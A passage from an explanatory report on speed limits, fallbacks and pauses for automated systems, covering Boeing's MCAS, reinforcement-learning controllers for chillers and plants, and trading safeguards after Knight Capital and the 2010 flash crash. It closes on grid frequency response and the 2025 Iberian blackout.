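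Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and immediately trim to relieve the force on the control column, according to the NTSB's 2019 safety recommendation report. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without simulating the faulty sensor that caused the movement, so the test pilots had no shaking column and no alerts about disagreeing instruments. The NTSB found that the crews on the two accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight the night before the first accident, had not responded as Boeing assumed. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider how all the possible alerts would affect pilots' recognition and response.

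Those alerts came from the same fault, so the response time had to include time to make sense of them. Boeing's limits might have been adequate for a crew that recognised the problem in four seconds and trimmed fully after every activation, but they gave much less protection to a crew that had to deal with several other apparent problems first.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in 2020, depends less on pilots responding quickly. It compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree by more than a set amount. It also activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overpower its stabiliser movement by pulling back on the control column.

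## Limits on learning systems that run buildings and industrial plants

In a building or factory, a learning system usually chooses setpoints, such as the temperature at which a chiller should deliver water, and sends them to the existing conventional controllers, which still move the pumps and valves. The systems in this section use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions whose results earn a higher numerical score, called the reward.

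In a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt, a learned controller replaces the rules that decided which heat sources ran and at what temperature (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, 2026). The plant's own controller still regulates temperatures and operates the pumps and valves in the right order.

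Like the ramped setpoint in the heating example, a speed limit at this upper level leaves the valves' speed unchanged but slows the learning system's correction of its own mistakes.

### The BCOOLER trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a learning system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tested with the air-conditioning company Trane. BCOOLER ran chiller plants, in which chillers cool water, pumps send the water around a building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The system is several years old, but its limits are unusually well documented.

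BCOOLER made a decision every five minutes. It read 50 measurements and generated up to about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of machines running. Every combination had to satisfy 59 constraints on actions. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and whether it would push any of 24 measured quantities out of bounds. BCOOLER discarded combinations that looked likely to exceed those bounds, using a wider safety margin where the networks disagreed.

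It usually chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of its 288 daily decisions, or about 14 times a day, it instead experimented on the working building, trying a promising but uncertain option to learn from the result.

For settings such as temperature and flow, each candidate differed from the previous value by an amount between a minimum and a maximum step. BCOOLER sampled small steps more densely than large ones. With steps from 0.5°F to 4°F, for example, it would try about as many between 0.5°F and 1°F as between 2°F and 4°F. Luo and colleagues do not publish the actual step sizes, but the maximum step limits how fast a setpoint can change. The chiller setpoints could range from 40°F to 52°F. A setpoint could cross that range in three decisions with a maximum step of 4°F, but would need twelve, or about an hour, with a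 maximum step of 1°F.

Chillers also had a minimum dwell time and could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. This made it harder to learn when to switch them. Before turning off a chiller, BCOOLER would have had to predict whether the others could cool the building for the next two hours, but its networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore used fixed rules for this decision instead of the networks.

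The constraints sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action. A step limit can easily contribute to this. If a setpoint is at 50°F and may move by only 1°F at a time, and a second rule then requires it to be below 47°F, no value satisfies both. The engineers worked with Trane to find and relax unnecessarily strict constraints.

The old rule-based controller took over automatically when BCOOLER found no permitted action or broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. People at either company could also switch BCOOLER off at any time. A person then had to switch it back on, and the cooling ran under the old rules until they did.

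### What the trials measured

The trials ran for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and the old controller ran each plant on alternate days, so that weather and demand would be similar for both. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions could still be affecting the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

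BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other. The comparison was fairly demanding, because engineers had tuned the old controller before the trials. BCOOLER also stayed within the bounds on measured quantities about as often as the old controller. But the trials took place between the warmer and cooler seasons, and the savings were smaller on hot days with heavy demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

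Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of their safeguards and other adjustments contributed. Testing one would have meant running two versions of BCOOLER through a range of weather, and the trials were too short for that. The results therefore show that the whole package worked at two sites, but not whether the step limit prevented any harm or how much more energy BCOOLER could have saved without it.

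### Smooth transfer in Google's data centres

BCOOLER grew out of a system that Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Google had first used AI to recommend cooling settings to its data centre operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work. The system Gamble and Gao describe changed the settings directly, every five minutes. A local controller in each data centre checked every action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

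One of the system's eight safety mechanisms was a "smooth transfer" when the AI lost control, to prevent sudden changes. Any fallback can cause such a change. Suppose the learned controller has set the chilled water to 50°F and the old rules call for 44°F. An immediate handover would drop the setpoint by six degrees in one step, which could make several chillers start at the same time. Lowering it by 1°F every five minutes would spread the change over half an hour.

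A slow handover can be the wrong choice if the AI was removed from control because the water was already too warm, since the water would stay too warm for longer. Gamble and Gao don't say how fast the transfer was or whether its speed depended on the reason for the handover.

They report average energy savings of about 30% compared with the data centres' own past performance. This is weaker evidence than BCOOLER's comparison of alternating days, because other things may also have changed. They also kept the AI within a narrow operating range and acknowledged that this reduced the possible savings.

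### Newer deployments

A chemical plant in Japan has a much longer record. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the manufacturer ENEOS Materials and the automation company Yokogawa chose a distillation tower for reinforcement learning that conventional controllers had not fully automated. Operators adjusted two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible.

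The companies trained the learning system on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. It then ran the tower by itself for 35 days in January and February 2022. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification. The system has been in routine use for more than four years, and ENEOS reports about 40% less steam use than under manual control.

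The learning system works within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active. Control Global gives no figures for how far or how often the system may move the valves. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage, so the report of four years without model-related problems comes from the companies themselves.

The Darmstadt deployment is smaller, but Lademann and colleagues disclose more about it. The controller makes a decision every three minutes, and for each heat source it can choose only "off" or one of two fixed temperature settings. The network includes two engines that produce both heat and electricity, and the manufacturer wants them to run for at least three hours at a time on average. The software applies that minimum to every run by removing the "off" option for 60 decisions after an engine starts.

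The old rules take over if the water in a storage tank becomes too hot or too cold. During production, the limits are 45°C and 85°C. Unlike BCOOLER, the learned controller resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range. An operator doesn't have to turn it back on, but if the learned controller is what pushed the temperature out of range, the two controllers could keep taking over from each other. The learned controller ran stably in the factory but performed much worse than it had in simulation.

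| System | Time between decisions | Limit on step size | Limit on switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres (2018) | 5 minutes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| BCOOLER (2022) | 5 minutes | Smallest and largest step, values not disclosed | Chillers at most once every 2 hours |
| ENEOS tower (since 2022) | Not disclosed | Rule-based limits, values not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Darmstadt heating network (2026) | 3 minutes | None disclosed, but only two fixed settings per heat source | Engines run for at least 3 hours |

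Both disclosed figures for switching are meant to protect machinery, so a person's response time was probably not a factor in setting them. Published evidence from working plants is also generally scarce. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### Penalising abrupt actions during training

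Engineers have three main ways to stop a learned controller from acting too abruptly. They can train it to favor smooth actions, correct its actions before they reach the plant, or set a fixed limit in the plant's own controller.

The first method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the controller changes its output. The penalty's formula affects what the controller learns. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) compares two formulas, one based on the size of each change and the other on the logarithm of one plus that size. A third common choice is the square of the change. The table shows the penalty each formula gives for raising a setpoint by 10 degrees, before any weighting.

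| Penalty based on | One jump of 10 degrees | Ten steps of 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the change | 100 | 10 |
| Size of the change | 10 | 10 |
| Logarithm of one plus the change | 2.4 | 6.9 |

The squared penalty favours small steps, like a rate-of-change limit, while the logarithmic penalty favours a single jump, more like an action-frequency limit. The logarithmic penalty may therefore suit a damper that wears out from constant small movements, but not a pipe that cracks when its temperature changes suddenly.

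Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties on the squared change, acceleration and jerk of a controller's output. They trained controllers for four simulated tasks, with five runs of each. The jerk penalty produced the smoothest control in every task and reduced the variation in jerk by 39% to 79%. In a simulated two-zone building based on data from a real one, the smoother controller switched equipment 60% less often.

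The average reward fell by about 30% for two simulated robots, one running and one hopping, and rose slightly for a simulated spacecraft landing. The hopping robot's results varied widely from run to run. Ahmed and colleagues describe the loss of performance as modest, but a plant owner might not accept a 30% drop.

A smooth change can also be fast. A setpoint that climbs by 5 degrees at every step has no jerk once the climb is under way, so the jerk penalty stays at zero however far the setpoint climbs.

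A penalty can't guarantee a limit, because the controller will still make a jump when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. For example, if the penalty for a jump is 10 points of reward and the expected gain is 12, the controller will jump. It may also behave differently in conditions that were not part of its training.

### Correcting an action before it is sent

The second method leaves the learned controller unchanged and adjusts each action before it reaches the plant. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) tested this on a simulated polymer reactor. The reaction gives off heat and can run away if the reactor gets too hot. The controller had to start the reactor and switch it between two grades of product.

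The researchers first trained a network to imitate conventional controllers, some of them badly tuned. A second network learned to predict how far an action would leave the temperature and the polymer concentration from their targets. Before each action took effect, the software shifted it in the direction that reduced the predicted error. The researchers designed the second network so that its predicted error had no false low points where the correction could get stuck.

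The correction raised the imitating network's average score from 39.5 to 71.3, on a scale where 0 is the worst run of the conventional controllers and 100 is the best. In the hardest task, the score rose from 4.7 to 66.9. The correction raised the score of a network trained by reinforcement learning only from 92.0 to 92.3.

The correction improved control mainly by making the controller act faster. The imitating network had been too slow to adjust the polymer concentration. The corrected controller more quickly increased the feed of the chemical that starts the reaction, and the concentration sometimes overshot its target. Durkin and colleagues did not limit how fast the actions could change, so their method can make a controller safer in one sense while speeding it up.

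Other correction methods come with a proof, but it depends on a model of the process. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that checks whether the system could return to a known safe state after each proposed action. The filter changes the action only if it can't establish, to a chosen probability, that the action is safe, and that probability is only as accurate as the filter's model. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a filter whose proof assumes continuous control. The version used in the experiments acts ten times a second and, as a last step, limits every command to the permitted range. Because it doesn't act continuously, the proof does not strictly cover it.

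A process plant usually needs its control system to meet constraints at every time step, which *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls hard safety. Most methods for teaching constraints provide only statistical safety, meaning that the system meets them on average. Rate limits are especially difficult to learn because the permitted range moves with every action. If a setpoint at 45°F may change by up to 1°F per action, the range is 44 to 46°F, but after a move to 46°F it becomes 45 to 47°F. According to *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026), a learned correction can also become inaccurate near the edge of the permitted range, where it needs to be accurate to enforce the limit.

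### A fixed limit in the plant's own controller

Of the three methods, only a fixed limit guarantees that the command never changes faster than a set rate. The correction filters need a model of the process, but the other two methods do not. For the minimum runtime of the Darmstadt engines, the software just has to track how long each engine has been running.

The guarantee covers only the command, and it depends on where the system applies the limit. BCOOLER enforced its maximum step size while generating candidate actions, so a bug in that code could have removed the limit. The building's own control system ran separate safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

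A fixed limit can also distort what a learning system learns if the system has no information about the limit. If the system chooses a setpoint of 50°F and the limiter changes it to 46°F, the system may learn that a setpoint of 50°F has much less effect than it really does. As with integrator windup, the remedy is to report the value actually applied. A designer can also combine a fixed limit with a penalty that makes the controller reach the limit only rarely.

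### Why tuning should change slowly

A learning system changes its own behaviour as well as the plant's settings, and both need to change slowly. Control engineers faced this problem long before neural networks when they used adaptive controllers, which measure how a process responds and adjust their own tuning to match.

Suppose an adaptive controller has to warm some water by 5°C. Opening a valve by 10 percentage points would eventually produce that rise, but the first 63% of it takes 20 minutes. The controller starts without an estimate of the valve's effect on the temperature. It opens the valve by 10 points, waits, and estimates the effect by dividing the temperature rise so far by the valve opening. It then uses this estimate to calculate the opening it needs.

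If the controller waits only five minutes, the water has warmed by just 1.1°C. The controller underestimates the valve's effect and opens the valve to 45 points, enough to warm the water eventually by almost 23°C. After another five minutes the water is already about 0.9°C too warm, but most of the warming is still to come. The new estimate of the valve's effect is still far too low, so the controller closes the valve only to 39 points. If it had waited an hour before its first estimate, the water would have warmed by about 4.75°C. The controller would have moved the valve to 10.5 points, and the water would have ended up only about 0.3°C too warm.

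A controller that adjusts its tuning before the process has had time to respond underestimates the valve's effect. Tuning that changes as fast as the process also makes stability harder to predict. Engineers usually check a feedback loop by treating its tuning as fixed, which works if the tuning barely changes while the process settles. Rapid switching between two settings can make a loop unstable even if each setting is stable by itself.

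BCOOLER acted every five minutes but retrained its networks only once a day, so each version made about 288 decisions. The engineers came to decide whether to deploy a new model mainly by testing it against relationships they knew to be true, such as how running a second chiller affects energy use when demand is low.

Slow tuning delays a controller's adjustment to sudden changes in the plant. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the building's main supply sensor, so BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F to get 45°F water. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2°F too warm. A day of operation added only about 300 examples to the roughly 10,000 from each earlier month, so the networks might have taken many days to unlearn the old offset. Until then, a fixed limit or a fallback to the old controller would have had to deal with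 the error.

### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises the owners of power stations, waterworks and similar infrastructure. It urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". If an AI system changes the control logic itself, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes of state that give a person a chance to step in.

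The guidance also tells owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decisions, and to be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual operation. It says that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these plants. The guidance is advice rather than regulation, and its main text sets no numerical limit on how far or how often an AI system may act.

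An owner would have to calculate a speed limit from the safety margin and the response time, as in the warehouse example. With the same 40-minute response time but a margin of only 4°F, a chilled-water setpoint could move by at most 0.5°F at each five-minute decision. A legitimate change of 8°F would take 16 decisions, or about 80 minutes, which may be too slow on a morning that turns hot.

Staff may also respond more slowly once the AI is in use. Like Bainbridge, CISA warns that staff who rely on automation can lose their manual skills, so a speed limit based on how quickly they respond today may later be too high.

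## Order limits and trading pauses in automated markets

The learning systems in the previous section made a decision every few minutes, but trading programs can send thousands of orders a second. Markets were therefore among the first places where automation became too fast for its supervisors to follow. Markets also record every order and trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure in detail.

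### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the program sent millions of orders that no customer had asked for. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

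Knight had just installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The code reused an on/off flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, and in 2005 moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked. When installing the new code, a technician forgot to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

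When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute and $115 a trade.

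From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that collected unmatched trades. The account held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. Their monitoring screen had no automatic alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the program from the market.

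The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. The next table shows estimates of what different caps would have allowed, assuming trades, positions and losses grew at a steady rate. The first two caps are invented, and the third is the account's $2 million limit.

| Cap | Trades allowed | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | $460 million |
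| 100 trades a second | 270,000 | $31 million |
| 1,000 trades for each customer order | 212,000 | $24 million |
| $2 million in total positions | 1,200 | $140,000 |

Knight's positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, and at that rate they would have passed $2 million in under a second. A limit for the whole firm would have to be much higher, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million. The cap of 100 trades a second is much less effective because it only slows the losses. To keep Knight's loss to $10 million over the 45 minutes its staff took to stop the trading, the cap would have to be about 32 trades a second, which could easily be too low for a broker of that size on a normal day.

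### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began with a program that had a speed limit. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes much of it and adds its own analysis of who was trading.

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A cap of this kind rises with the market's activity. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program may sell 900 in the next, and if they exchange 80,000, it may sell 7,200, even if most of that volume is fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth.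 During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

The most active traders could not absorb this much selling. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 high-frequency accounts, which accounted for about a third of trading volume on the three days before the crash but rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them. Near the bottom of the crash, long-term sellers sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute. The researchers conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders.

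Craig Donohue, then chief executive of CME, the company that ran the futures exchange, describes the final moments in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). At 2:45:28, the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. Nearly half of that fall took only 5 milliseconds and came from stop orders, instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

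This triggered an automatic five-second pause. Traders could still enter orders, but the exchange did not match them until the pause ended.

| Moment | E-mini price |
|---|---|
| Half a second before the pause | about 1,068.75 |
| Start of the pause | 1,056.00 |
| First price after the pause | 1,056.75 |
| About three minutes later | 1,097 |

The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. The timing suggests that the pause helped. It interrupted the chain of stop orders and gave buyers time to enter orders after buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. More than 20,000 trades that afternoon were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and shares in the consultancy Accenture briefly sold for one cent.

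But nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause. Exchanges pause trading after unusually fast price falls, some of which would reverse anyway as bargain hunters arrive. The price of a fund tracking the same index began rising at almost the same moment although its own market had not paused, perhaps because traders were following the futures price. The futures market had still not returned to normal after the pause. According to FIA, a futures industry association, regulators found that the gap between buying and selling prices closed quickly, but far fewer orders were waiting than before. Donohue also had an interest in showing that his exchange's safeguard had worked.

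Donohue blames some of the falls in individual shares on limits that covered only one exchange. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders went to other exchanges, where the price fell to one cent within two minutes. Procter & Gamble's shares followed a similar pattern. His third example, 3M, fits less well because, according to the times he gives, its shares reached their lowest price almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in them.

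The market-wide circuit breaker, which halts all trading after a large fall, was not triggered. The Dow Jones share index fell by slightly less than 10%, and a halt at that time of day required a fall of 20%.

### American limits on brokers and share prices

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers that connect directly to exchanges to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also block orders that appear to be duplicates, or whose price or size looks wrong, either in a single order or across orders placed over a short period. Each firm chooses suitable thresholds and must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

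These requirements already applied to Knight. Its staff had listed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the order-splitting program failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The requirements have barely changed since. In September 2025, the SEC extended the rule's record-keeping requirements without adding new ones, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025).

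A second American system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, restricts the price of each share on every exchange, so orders can't avoid the limit by going to another exchange, as orders for Accenture shares did. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If buying or selling interest stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes and then restarts with an auction.

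Because the average moves with the price, the band limits how fast the price can change. A price that falls steadily by 1% a minute is about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so a steady fall has to reach about 2% a minute before it hits a 5% band. At just under that rate, a share could lose almost a fifth of its value in ten minutes without a pause. The E-mini fell by only about 0.3% a minute on average before its final drop, so a band like this would probably not have paused it. CME's mechanism was designed to detect a chain of stop orders instead.

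The exchanges review the price bands every year, and the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust them. The main change is their extension to overnight trading. In April 2026, the SEC allowed Nasdaq to open for 23 hours a day on weekdays, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The SEC has since approved the overnight bands, which the exchanges will introduce in two phases. The LULD Plan's members expect the longer hours and the new bands to begin on 6 December 2026. Fewer people trade at night, so a single faulty program could move prices further, and fewer staff may be at work to notice.

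### Throttles and kill functions in Europe

European Union rules, in force since 2018, put more of the emphasis on how often a program acts. A firm that trades by algorithm must cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. It must also count how many times each strategy has repeated itself and automatically disable the strategy after a preset number, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This combines a cumulative limit with an automatic pause, and it closely matches the Knight fault, in which one function repeated the same step without end. (A later section covers similar counters for AI agents.)

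The firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds. At its average speed, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades and lost about $850,000 in that time. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought before someone used the kill function.

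Exchanges must also limit how many orders each member may send per second, be able to cancel a member's orders themselves, and halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply. A 2024 directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 29 September 2025, requires exchanges to publish the circumstances that lead to a trading halt and the principles behind their settings for halts.

Kirilenko and colleagues are sceptical of taxes, fees and limits aimed at fast traders. They argue that fast traders would pass the cost on to everyone else, and that the least sophisticated investors would pay the most. They prefer short pauses that end with an auction, because an auction makes buyers and sellers respond together instead of racing each other. But their argument concerns everyday trading. A throttle set far above normal activity would have little effect on an ordinary day and would still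 catch a fault like Knight's.

### Do traders rush to act before a pause?

Traders, unlike boilers, may behave differently because a limit is near. If they expect trading to stop when the market has fallen 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at 6%, which makes the pause more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted its share markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first day. Three days later it hit both again, reaching the second within about two minutes of reopening. The regulator withdrew the system after four trading days. This looks like a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, but Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, and some of the selling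 might have happened anyway.

Studies of many individual shares provide better evidence, but their results conflict. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) used prices from within the trading day in Taiwan, where a share could move at most 7% from the previous day's close, to test whether prices accelerated as they neared the limit. After accounting for usual momentum, they found strong evidence of acceleration towards the upper limit but only weak evidence towards the lower one. The weak result for the lower limit is surprising if traders' fear of being unable to sell causes the acceleration.

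Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, tested the same idea on the Spanish exchange and found no magnet effect. Even when a price was very close to its limit, it usually did not reach it. In Spain, a share that hit its limit went into an auction lasting only a few minutes, while in Taiwan it could stay stuck for the rest of the day. Traders have less reason to hurry if they can trade again in five minutes, so the length of the interruption may explain the difference. The two markets also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

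Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the trading pauses introduced in the United States after the flash crash. They compared price movements that triggered a pause with similar ones that didn't. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. Pauses tended to break a price trend and helped the market find a new price, but afterwards prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. A pause therefore seems useful for stopping a runaway price, but it doesn't calm the market.

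### Slowing a market to end races for speed

Some economists want to slow markets mainly to reduce the advantage of speed rather than to prevent faults. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that processing orders one at a time rewards speed too much, because the first trader to react to news gets the trade, even with a lead of only a microsecond.

Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at $10.00, and public news makes it worth $10.05. The dealer rushes to cancel the offer while nine other firms rush to accept it. If all ten are equally fast, the dealer wins one race in ten and loses five cents a share in the other nine. Dealers make up for these losses by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy from and sell to ordinary investors. Every firm also has a reason to keep spending on speed, although only one can win each race.

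Budish and colleagues looked for these races in the prices of the E-mini and the fund that tracks the same index. Price differences between the two typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. Faster equipment raised the speed needed to win a race, but the profit from winning hardly changed.

"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders and match them all at a single price at regular intervals, such as every 100 milliseconds. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would then benefit from its speed only when news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of an interval, which is 0.1% of the time. When news arrives earlier, all firms can submit their orders in time, so they compete on price.

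A simpler measure is a speed bump, which delays every incoming order equally. The American exchange IEX uses a delay of 350 microseconds. An equal delay doesn't change who arrives first, so it doesn't end a race by itself. IEX's bump works because the exchange can update the prices of certain orders already waiting to trade without the delay, before a faster trader can take advantage of the outdated prices.

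The main objection to the proposal is that fast trading also has benefits. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used the gradual introduction of automatic price updates on the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading, and found that it narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. This is good evidence for automating trading, but it doesn't show that making automated trading a few microseconds faster is worthwhile.

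Another objection is that the races may cost too little to justify redesigning the market. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade, and found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. The most common length was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, though many races lasted longer. The races cost investors about 0.0042% of the value traded, or $4.20 on a $100,000 trade. The paper estimated the total across the world's share markets at about $5 billion a year, so either side can cite it.

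An exchange also takes a risk if it switches to batch matching when others don't, because prices elsewhere keep moving while its traders wait for the next match. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Neither a five-second nor a 100-millisecond interval would have given Knight's staff enough time to find the fault in their system.

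## Keeping emergency responses fast

A stock exchange can stop trading for five minutes and start again, but nobody can pause a power grid. Generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment, and when a large power station fails, others must fill the gap within seconds. A speed limit that held them back could cause a blackout. This is the main engineering objection to speed limits: a limiter slows correct emergency commands as well as wrong ones, and sometimes the slow action is the dangerous one. (A later section covers the same problem in cyber defence.)

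Engineers usually keep emergency responses fast by assigning them to a separate protective function. The main controller makes routine changes under a speed limit, while the protective function acts at full speed when a measurement crosses a fixed value. The thermal cut-out on a hot water cylinder works this way, as does a trading pause. The protective function can be simple because it has little to do.

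### Ramp limits and the first seconds after a failure

Grid engineers use ramp limits to cap how fast a power station's output can change. For example, Puerto Rico's technical requirements for new solar and wind farms limited changes in output to 10% of capacity per minute, so that other power stations could adjust in time. A solar farm can stay within this limit as its output rises by holding back some of its power. When a cloud covers the panels, the farm needs a battery to slow the drop in output.

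A limit like this would be far too slow after a sudden failure. On a 50-hertz (Hz) grid, large generators rotate in step with the grid's 50 cycles a second. If one power station fails, the others supply the missing power from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. That energy is proportional to the square of the speed, which gives

rate of fall = missing power × frequency ÷ (2 × stored energy)

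Suppose a grid's rotating machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy and the grid loses a 2-gigawatt power station. Its frequency then falls by 0.25 Hz a second. In Britain, automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, begins at 48.8 Hz. At this rate, the frequency would reach that threshold in 4.8 seconds.

How far the grid's frequency falls depends on how quickly reserves fill the gap. The table compares three kinds of reserve, each able to supply the full 2 gigawatts. It leaves out load shedding and the small drop in demand as customers' motors slow down.

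| Reserve | Starts after | Full power after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | Frequency stops falling at 49.8 Hz |
| Power stations held ready | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | Frequency stops falling at 48.5 Hz |
| Batteries with a limit of 10% a minute | 0.5 seconds | 10 minutes | Frequency passes 48.8 Hz after about 4.8 seconds |

The batteries in the last row could save the grid, but the ramp limit keeps them below 1% of their full power until after load shedding begins.

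The other two rows are close to real services. Britain pays batteries to reach full power within one second, and its older primary response service allowed ten. Continental Europe allows 30 seconds for its main frequency reserve. The continental grid is much larger and stores more energy, so the same loss makes the frequency fall more slowly.

A grid that is already breaking up can lose frequency much faster. INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute, reported that the frequency in Portugal fell by more than 1.5 Hz a second during the April 2025 blackout. At that rate, it would drop from 50 to 48.8 Hz in 0.8 seconds, before even the one-second batteries reached full power.

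### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The collapse began with too much voltage rather than too little power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, calls it the first blackout of this kind in Europe and attributes it to several interacting causes.

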